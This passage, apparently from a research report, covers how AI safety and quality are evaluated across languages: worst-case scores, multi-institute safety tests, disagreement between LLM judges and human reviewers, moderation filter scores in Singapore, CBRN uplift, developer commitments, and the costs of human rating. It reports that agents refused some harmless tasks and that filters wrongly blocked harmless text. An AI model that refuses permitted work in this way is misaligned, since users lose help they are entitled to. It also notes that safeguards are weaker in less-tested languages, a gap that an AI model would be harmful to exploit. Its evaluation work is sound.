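The limit rises to about 12% if the judge detects only half of the failures. The calculation also assumes that the 48 requests are typical of the harmful requests that Telugu speakers make, which is doubtful if the developer translated them from English. A results table that shows only "0 failures" leaves out these uncertainties, and readers will probably take it as a pass.

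Untested languages can also appear to have passed, because summary scores leave them out. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier harmlessness scores for four models, all now long out of date, and adds each model's lowest score. The last column below is calculated from the same data, using only the eight languages in which all four models have a score.

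| Model | Average | Lowest score | Lowest score in the eight shared languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 79.0 (Japanese) |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 36.8 (Hindi) |

Llama-2's lowest score is slightly better than ChatGPT's only because ChatGPT's lowest score is in Bengali, and Llama-2 has no scores in Bengali or Arabic. In the languages where both models have scores, ChatGPT's lowest score is 15.5 points higher than Llama-2's.

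Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest score because an average can hide a dangerous result, such as Vicuna's in Bengali. But testing another language can lower a model's lowest score and never raise it, so developers who test few languages will tend to look better unless they also have to list the languages they tested.

People can also extend safety claims to untested languages in other ways. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of the English-only safety papers they reviewed never mention that the language was English, so readers may assume that the findings apply to all languages. Meta reported adversarial safety tests of Llama 3 in eight languages, and other developers later adapted the model for Indonesian, which wasn't one of the eight.

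### How much safety work covers other languages

Safeguards can be weaker in languages that developers have tested less, but most safety research concerns English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from the main language technology conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, then removed those unrelated to safety. For 2024, they counted 118 papers on English alone and 35 that covered other languages. Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as many papers as English.

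They conclude that the imbalance has become more pronounced. The gap grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but mainly because the whole field grew. Papers covering other languages made up 14% of the total in 2020 (one paper out of seven) and about 23% in both 2023 and 2024.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general abilities. Only 7 of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the ability benchmarks. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Mustafa and Wu included the ability benchmarks partly as models of good method. The lack of any allowance for dialects or for mixing languages in 18 of the safety benchmarks is a clearer weakness.

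Few developers' reports describe safety testing in several languages. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 highly ranked models with published reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues later audited 23 releases and found four with multilingual safety tests. The two counts used different criteria, so they don't show a decline.

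### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have run some of the few safety tests in which a model gets the same requests in several languages and people check the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

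The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Native speakers checked the translations. An LLM judge and reviewers from the institutes both marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable. The published safety rates use the reviewers' verdicts.

Reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. English was not the safest language on privacy, where it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

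The judge and the reviewers often disagreed:

| Language | Responses on which the judge and reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

In Japanese and Telugu, these disagreements are as large as the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the Japanese responses and disagrees with reviewers on 18.9%. The reviewers' acceptance rate could be anywhere from 71% to 91%, depending on how many of the disputed responses the judge accepted.

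The most common cause was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model explained what such a test requires and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the reviewer found that it encouraged invading the man's privacy.

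The low figure for Cantonese is weak evidence that the judge understood the language. The Cantonese set had only 148 prompts, all on privacy and intellectual property, and left out attempts to get round safeguards, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English. The Cantonese reviewers also found the judge the most problematic part of the exercise. For example, it treated some information as private although the authorities or organisations concerned had deliberately made it public.

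Some of the Telugu results show how a model can be judged safe merely because a test found no problem. When a prompt asked about a private person's family, one model replied with nonsense about a film star, partly in English. The reply revealed nothing private, but it is not evidence that the model would protect private information. If a developer counts such replies as safe, the apparent safety could disappear once a later version handles Telugu better.

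Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. Most languages had few reviewers, and the results come from one run per language.

A later exercise tested AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or transferring money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Hindi was new, while Cantonese and Malay were absent. One AI judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. The other judge, whose developer lists only English as supported, differed on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

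One agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the other 23%, with no consistent pattern by language. These rates reflect more than danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some harmless tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent is dangerous, overcautious or incompetent, and each problem would need a different remedy.

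### Missed harm and blocked speech

A safeguard can fail by letting harmful content through or by blocking harmless content. Measuring only one of these errors is misleading, because a filter that blocks every message lets no harm through. Mustafa and Wu cite an experiment on filters that block text a language model predicts poorly. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. A developer who tested them only on harmful queries could conclude that they worked well.

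Only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks measure wrongful blocking directly, and 7 ignore it. These counts are approximate. When the second author rescored 12 of the 37 benchmarks without knowing the first author's scores, their scores matched exactly only 51% of the time. They then resolved their differences by going back to the papers.

Measuring both errors can change the conclusion. In LinguaSafe, one of the five benchmarks, Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Without the second result, a developer might have concluded that Claude's safeguards worked better in Arabic and Thai.

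Safety tests rely on a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of content that count as harmful. A taxonomy written for English speakers can lead filters to miss harmful content and block harmless content elsewhere. Yong and colleagues point out that in Southeast Asia "banana" can be an insult for Asian people who seem to have adopted Western values. A filter based only on the fruit meaning would miss the insult. The Chinese word *diǎo* is a vulgar word for penis, but it can also praise remarkable talent, so a filter that relies on the literal meaning would block the compliment.

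Safety taxonomies can also omit whole categories of risk. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesia, has seven categories that appear in neither of two widely used taxonomies. They include regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's official philosophy. Local categories aren't necessarily better. A rule against separatism could help stop incitement to violence, but it could also block peaceful political speech, and Indonesians may disagree about what the rule should cover.

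Laws also differ between countries. One prompt in the institutes' joint test was meant to check whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewers applied the law of Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Helping the user would not have infringed copyright there, but the test's designers intended it to count as a failure.

### A moderation filter in Singapore

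Online platforms use automatic filters to moderate posts and chatbot conversations. RabakBench tests 13 commercial and open-source filters on language as people use it in Singapore, including Singlish, an English-based creole that mixes in Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. For two of the filters, Mustafa and Wu give RabakBench F1 scores, which penalise both missed harm and false alarms.

| Filter | F1 in Singlish | F1 in another language of Singapore |
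|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 66.50% | 0.06% (Chinese) |
| WildGuard | 78.89% | 2.32% (Tamil) |

Amazon's filter scored 0.06% in Chinese, so it must have missed nearly all the harmful messages. Even a filter that flagged half of all messages at random would score far higher, unless harmful messages were extremely rare in the test.

A company that tested the filter only in Singlish would not discover this, and might also miss it in its records later. The filter would block hardly any Chinese messages, so a manager who counted blocked messages would conclude that Chinese-speaking users rarely sent anything that should be blocked. To find the problem, someone who reads Chinese would have to check messages that the filter let through.

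The Singlish score is not enough to approve the filter for Singlish either, because harmful messages are usually much rarer on a platform than in a test. Suppose a filter catches 70% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of the test messages are harmful, 93% of its flags are correct, but on a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, only 12% are. A company could still use such a filter to choose which messages a moderator reads first, but it shouldn't let the filter delete messages automatically.

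These are benchmark results for particular versions of the filters, and Amazon may have improved its product since. They don't measure how much harm reached users on a live platform. Mustafa and Wu found little evidence of that kind for any benchmark. Only one of the 27, S-Eval, had been used by a company to test a deployed system.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack, are especially concentrated in English (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026). Such weapons and attacks could harm anyone, whereas a moderation filter that fails in Chinese mostly harms people who read Chinese.

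An English test can underestimate the danger a model poses even if its safeguards work equally well in every language, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages and the model may be able to provide it.

The brief also recommends measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a user could do without it. A model can provide more uplift in a language it handles worse. Suppose someone using only web search could complete 40% of a task in English and 10% in another language, and the model raises these to 50% and 35% (invented figures). The model does worse in the other language, but it adds 25 points there and only 10 in English. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants a separate baseline for each language. The larger uplift would apply only to people who can't search effectively in English.

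Nobody can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the brief suggests tiers of testing. Developers would run full tests in a set of priority languages and basic tests in others, and set a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards would cover more languages than tests of ordinary use. The brief also advises developers to validate LLM judges separately in each language. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that developers can tell whether the model or a filter around it has failed.

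Such tests are hard to staff because each reviewer has to be both a native speaker and an expert in, say, virology, and export controls may limit who can read the questions. The brief doesn't name the languages in each tier, define the minimum level or state what a developer should do if a model falls below it. It gives developers a reasonable plan but no evidence that any has followed it.

### What developers have promised and what the law requires

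In February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary. One is about data on how people use AI, and the other is about multilingual evaluation.

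Accounts of the second commitment differ. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* describes it as a clear but nonbinding requirement for developers to run multilingual evaluations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* gives a weaker version, in which organisations and governments agree to collaborate on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages. Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by helping to build a Hausa test, without running the test on its own model or publishing a score.

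A second commitment followed on September 21, 2026, with 60 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), they aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to work on open data, benchmarks, practical tools and responsible use.

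The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the text of the commitment, includes the hope that model developers will use the new benchmarks, but it doesn't oblige any signatory to test a model, publish the results or delay a release. It also doesn't define what being able to use AI means, so a signatory could count people as reached because a voice assistant accepts their language, even if its answers are poor. The coalition intends to settle its governance over the coming year and could still add a definition.

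The EU's AI Act legally requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Under the code's safety chapter, evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

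External validity means that results from a test hold in real conditions. The code's requirement, as the network summarises it, doesn't mention languages. One can still argue that it calls for multilingual testing, because a developer with only English tests would struggle to show external validity for a model that many people use in Greek or Maltese. A developer could argue in response that English tests are enough for a risk such as bioweapons. The network itself advises comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. A sample of English answers would hardly be representative for a multilingual product, but this advice is guidance and not law.

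### Disclosing gaps or restricting use

The main argument for releasing a model with its gaps disclosed is that withholding it also has drawbacks. If developers had to test every language fully before release, they might drop smaller languages. Fongbe speakers would then lose help even with tasks where a mistake does little harm. Yong and colleagues call for a disclaimer wherever a developer has done no safety training in a language, so that its speakers can make an informed decision about the risk.

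How good a model has to be depends on the task. Let b be the benefit of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one and q the share of answers that are right. If the alternative is no answer at all, the model helps on average when

q × b > (1 − q) × c, which means q > c/(b + c)

For recipe ideas, a bad answer might do about as much harm as a good one does good, so the model only has to be right more than half the time. If a wrong medicine dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be right more than 95% of the time. If the best available estimate for an untested language is that 60% to 90% of answers are right, the model is accurate enough for recipes but not for doses. If users could ask a nurse instead, the model would have to do better than the nurse.

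The argument for restriction is that disclosure often doesn't reach the people at risk. A Bengali-speaking patient is unlikely to read an English technical report before using a clinic's chatbot, and someone whose post is deleted by a filter didn't choose to use it. Publishing a detailed list of languages in which a model is weak could also help people who want to misuse it. For the most serious risks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing the methods and overall results while keeping sensitive test items private.

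A developer can restrict its claims, for example by stating that it has validated a medical chatbot only in English and French. This takes little effort and would prevent some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't stop people from using the chatbot in other languages. One of the two models in the first joint test officially supported only English but could answer in other languages. Neither model officially supported Cantonese.

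Restricting particular uses in untested languages makes more sense than blocking all use. A full block would be more effective, but it would turn away everyone who speaks those languages, including people who only want a recipe. A clinic could let its chatbot explain opening hours in Swahili but send questions about doses to a nurse until Swahili speakers have checked the chatbot's answers.

Releasing a model with a warning is reasonable when users can read the warning, bear most of the risk themselves and can easily ignore a bad answer. When a mistake would harm someone else or be hard to undo, the developer or the organisation using the model should limit that use to languages in which someone has tested it. A disclaimer doesn't protect anyone when a model gives help with weapons, so the safeguards have to work in every language the model can understand, including those its developer doesn't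 officially support.

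## What can be done where no validated metric exists

A developer who wants to offer a chatbot in a language without a validated metric can still gather evidence about how well it works, most directly by asking speakers of the language to rate it. Automatic scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed. Some tests need no raters, but they give weaker evidence.

### What human ratings cost

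*SSA-COMET* reports paying each rater about $590 for 3,300 ratings, or 18 cents per rating, and $700 for professional translations of 1,500 sentences. With two raters, the total was about $1,880 per language.

A study that only compares two translation systems can be much smaller. Suppose two people rate both systems' translations of the same sentences from 0 to 100. They can check each translation against the source sentence, so they don't need reference translations. Suppose also that the gap between the systems' ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points across sentences. The table shows how many sentences the study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

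| Real difference between the systems | Sentences | Ratings | Cost at 18 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | 196 | $35 |
| 5 points | 196 | 784 | $140 |
| 2 points | 1,225 | 4,900 | $880 |

These figures fit earlier research cited by Kreutzer and colleagues, in which about 1,500 sentences were usually enough to rank even closely matched translation systems. Evaluators can use the same ratings to check a metric. If a metric's correlation with human ratings is 0.5 on 200 translations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60. That is precise enough to tell a useful metric from a useless one, but not to choose between two good ones.

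Recruiting and training the raters adds to the cost, and wages vary. A Northern Sámi speaker in Norway who earned $30 an hour and took two minutes per rating would cost $1 per rating.

### Finding people who can rate

Some speakers rate inconsistently, so *SSA-COMET* tested candidate raters on 20 translations, two of which appeared twice to check whether they got similar scores each time. The study also looked for careless answers, such as a low score with no error marked. Two raters counted as agreeing on a translation if their scores were less than 20 points apart.

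That standard is easy to meet when most translations are good, which may be why the Zulu and Igbo raters passed the test and later disagreed. Two people who scored every translation at random between 81 and 100 would always be within 20 points of each other, yet their scores would be unrelated. Including some deliberately damaged translations would help identify such raters.

Where few people read the language well, raters can listen to translations instead. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) had crowdworkers judge ten WMT translation systems by ear, and the resulting ranking was largely the same as the one from judgments of the written text. Listening would suit people like the Fongbe raters, who spoke their language well but seldom wrote it.

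The voice may introduce errors of its own or hide errors in the text. A synthetic voice might get a Fongbe tone wrong, while a person reading aloud might correct a mistake without noticing. Raters could also listen to translations known to be good, which would show how much the voice alone lowers the scores.

### Combining a few ratings with many automatic scores

Prediction-powered evaluation uses automatic scores to get a more precise estimate from a small number of human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts this statistical method to comparing two translation systems. People rate both systems' translations of L sentences, and a metric scores those translations as well as both systems' translations of U more sentences. For each sentence, d is the first system's human rating minus the second's, and f is the same difference in metric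 scores.

estimated difference = d̄ + λ × (f̄ᵤ − f̄ₗ)

Here d̄ and f̄ₗ are the averages of d and f over the rated sentences, and f̄ᵤ is the average of f over the unrated ones. The weight λ converts metric points into rating points.

Suppose people rate the first system 6 points higher than the second on 100 sentences. The first system's metric score is also higher, by 0.05 on those sentences but by only 0.03 on 2,000 others, which suggests that the rated sentences happened to favor the first system. If λ is 100, its estimated lead falls to 6 + 100 × (0.03 − 0.05) = 4 points.

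If the rated sentences are a random sample, f̄ᵤ and f̄ₗ are equal on average. For any fixed λ, the correction therefore averages out to zero, and even a badly biased metric can't bias the estimate. The metric affects only the estimate's variance:

variance = Var(d)/L − 2λ × Cov(d, f)/L + λ² × Var(f) × (1/L + 1/U)

This is smallest when λ = Cov(d, f) / (Var(f) × (1 + L/U)). If r is the correlation between d and f, putting that λ into the formula gives:

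variance = Var(d)/L × (1 − r² × U/(L + U))

With human ratings alone, the variance is Var(d)/L. When U is much larger than L, U/(L + U) is close to 1, so using the metric reduces the variance by a fraction of about r². Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of rated sentences, the developer can cut that number by about the same fraction without losing precision.

| Correlation r | Human ratings saved | Sentences to rate instead of 1,000 |
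|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 990 |

The method therefore helps least where it would be most useful, because languages with few raters also tend to have weak metrics.

Most published correlations also overstate the saving. They show how well a metric scores individual translations, but the saving depends on r, which shows how well the metric measures the difference between two translations of the same sentence. On six WMT datasets, r averaged between 0.17 and 0.25 across all metrics and pairs of systems, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for individual translations. A correlation of 0.25 saves only about 6% of the ratings. The best metrics save more, but these datasets cover well-resourced languages such as German, Russian and Chinese.

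Whether r is positive or negative makes no difference, because the formula squares it. If COMET consistently gave higher scores to worse Fongbe translations, λ would be negative, and COMET could still somewhat reduce the number of ratings needed.

Having both systems translate the same sentences can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than the metric does. Gao and colleagues calculated that if the systems translated different sentences, the variance of the human-only estimate would rise by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. A developer would have to increase the number of rated sentences by the same percentage to make up for it.

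Very small samples are risky because the developer has to estimate λ and the variance from the same few ratings. In simulations with 20 rated sentences, a standard significance test gave false alarms up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. It repeatedly reverses the sign of the differences for randomly chosen sentences, recalculates the overall difference, and counts how often it is as large as the observed one.

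Relying on automatic scores alone is much riskier than combining them with human ratings. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from an LLM judge's scores, only about 30% of the intervals contained the true difference. Adding human ratings raised that share to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

### Having a model talk to itself

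Some tests need neither raters nor a judge that knows the language. In Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, two copies of the same model have to pass information to each other in the language being tested. There are three tasks:

- **Twenty questions:** One copy knows a secret word. The other has a list of 100 words and can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find it.
- **Reading:** One copy has a passage. The other has a multiple-choice question about it and can ask up to ten yes-or-no questions before choosing an answer.
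- **Code:** One copy describes a short computer program in words, and the other writes the program from the description.

A simple program checks whether the final answer is right. Another program identifies the language, so that the copies can't succeed by switching to English. This second program recognises 2,102 languages, far more than any test with human-written answers covers. The researchers tested eight models, all now out of date, in 30 languages. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates by how much data each language has.

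| Task | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | 76% | 73% | 69% | 45% |
| Reading | 86% | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Code | 88% | 89% | 87% | 75% |

Success shows that the model can write the language well enough for another copy of itself to understand, but not that a speaker would understand it. If a model always confuses the Hausa words for "left" and "right", both copies will make the same mistake and may still finish the task. Song and colleagues also point out that a clumsy message counts as much as an elegant one if it gets the information across.

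A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model can fail by playing badly even if it writes the language well. The researchers examined 160 of GPT-4o's conversations in English and Korean and found that most failures at twenty questions came from poor questioning, such as guessing too early. In the reading task, two small models scored 25% and 23% in low-resource languages, about the same as guessing among four answers.

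Scores on the three tasks correlated at 0.76 or higher with scores on three existing multilingual tests. This gives the method some support, but larger models tend to do better on almost any test, which would by itself produce a high correlation. The tasks also need some language resources. The reading task requires a passage, and the secret words come from Google Translate.

These tests are best for finding languages in which a model fails completely. A developer could get stronger evidence by replacing one copy of the model with a person, who would guess the word or choose the answer from what the other copy wrote.

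### Samiksha: starting from the people who will use a chatbot

Accurate scoring is of little use if the test contains the wrong questions. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues tested a sexual-health chatbot for an underserved community in India on 330 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. They argue that evaluation of such chatbots still depends heavily on benchmarks designed around Western norms.

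Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, began with local organisations and speakers instead. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe how they made it:

1. The researchers interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes an answer useful. Four of the organisations had already used chatbots.
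2. Fifteen native speakers wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language, on topics from the interviews.
3. Twenty-three native speakers rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also compared answers in pairs and recorded their reasons aloud.

One person asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue fever, and another whether wearing jeans at night makes women less fertile. A third asked what to do when older relatives say to breastfeed a newborn immediately but hospital doctors prevent it. A translated American medical exam is unlikely to include any of these questions.

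The researchers also had 260 questions from a real chatbot's records translated, but left them out of the evaluation. Many were too vague without the rest of the conversation, such as a request for information about "implants".

People preferred the Chinese model Qwen3 in all three languages, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the Indian model Sarvam-M. Both put Llama 3.1 last. GPT-4o and a second LLM judge gave most answers nearly full marks. The two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's. If r were also 0.13, using such a judge in prediction-powered evaluation would save less than 2% of the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of the disagreement, but a developer who relied on GPT-4o would have chosen a different model from the one people preferred.

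The raters said accuracy was hard to judge, so a fluent answer with a wrong dose could still get a good rating. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts should rate accuracy and safety separately. The question writers were also not typical patients. They were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had studied beyond high school. The examples they received also influenced what they wrote, and one about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites.

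Consulting local organisations doesn't produce a single standard for a good answer, so a developer would still have to decide whose preferences to follow. One organisation wanted reassuring answers, even if slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers heard that community health workers tended to prefer short answers and patients longer ones.

Each question cost 10 rupees and each rating task cost 20. At those rates, writing the 810 questions cost about $95, and one rating for each of the 2,430 answers would cost about $560. The full cost was higher because these figures exclude the coordinators' work training the workers and reviewing the questions, as well as the time the health organisations gave for free. The researchers plan to pay such organisations in future.

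### Reporting results and gaps

Whichever method developers use, readers need enough detail to judge the result. Kreutzer and colleagues make five recommendations for testing models in many languages and use an experiment to show why each one matters.

| Recommendation | What the experiment found |
|---|---|
| Use prompts written in the language, or check the quality of translations | Translating prompts into another language and back raised one model's average lead from 18 points to as much as 32 |
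| Test whether differences could be due to chance | A few Hebrew prompts were enough to separate two models, but 300 Chinese prompts were not |
| Report each language and task as well as averages | The model in second place overall came fourth in mathematics in the languages with the fewest speakers |
| Examine where the models' answers differ | The model that won overall lost on mathematics and puzzles |
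| Publish the prompts, settings, code and outputs | In Japanese, changing how randomly the models chose their words turned a 10-point deficit into a 43-point lead |

GPT-4o was the judge in most of these experiments, and its agreement with people was low in languages other than English. The results therefore show how much the choice of method can change a comparison, but not which model is better.

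The checklist that accompanies the recommendations includes an item on whether the metric is adequate for every language in the evaluation, but none on which languages the developer left out. A developer who tested a model thoroughly in German alone could satisfy every item and still advertise the model as supporting 50 languages.

A results table should therefore include untested languages and state how the developer checked the scoring. The next table is an invented example for a health chatbot.

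| Language | Acceptable answers | Questions | Who scored the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 91% (88% to 94%) | 400, written in French | Two speakers and a nurse |
| Swahili | 78% (74% to 82%) | 400, translated and corrected by speakers | Two speakers and a nurse |
| Hausa | 84% | 400, machine-translated | An LLM judge that nobody has checked in Hausa |
| Fongbe | Not tested | – | – |
| All other languages | Not tested | – | – |

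(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

Without the last two columns, a reader would conclude that the chatbot is better in Hausa than in Swahili. The reader might also not notice that Fongbe is missing if the last two rows were left out. The table should name every language that the product offers or that many of its users write, but it doesn't have to list all 7,000 languages.

Later models may learn a benchmark's questions if the developer publishes them all. A presentation at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, advised against releasing a benchmark whose results will inform important decisions. As with sensitive safety tests, a developer can publish the method and results, keep most of the questions private, and let outside researchers inspect the private questions.

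### Whether testing delays access

These demands might lead developers to delay or drop support for small languages rather than test them. A community with few qualified raters could also face requests from every developer at once.

The delay can be short where a trained workforce exists. Karya, which offers paid digital work to people in low-income communities, reports in *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* that it completed one of the largest multilingual human evaluations of language models within three weeks. The whole Samiksha project took about three months. But Karya already had a large network of workers in India, and many smaller languages have no such network. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* warns that countries in the Global South may lack the means to evaluate AI systems even as they start to use them widely.

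Cost is a weak reason for a large company not to collect human ratings. At the rates *SSA-COMET* reports, ratings that can detect a 5-point difference would cost about $14,000 for 100 languages. Using two raters and a full set of reference translations for each language would bring the total to about $188,000. Even if recruitment and higher wages made this several times higher, a leading AI developer could afford it. A university group or a small local company might not be able to, and a rule that applied equally to all developers could push out those who know the language best. Sharing test questions and human ratings would reduce the cost and the burden on small communities.

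The objection applies most strongly to requiring full testing before any release, and much less to honest reporting. Writing "not tested" takes almost no time and needs no raters. But if regulators or customers treated that entry as a failure, developers might block the language to avoid it, which would reduce access. Regulators and customers should treat the entry as missing information.
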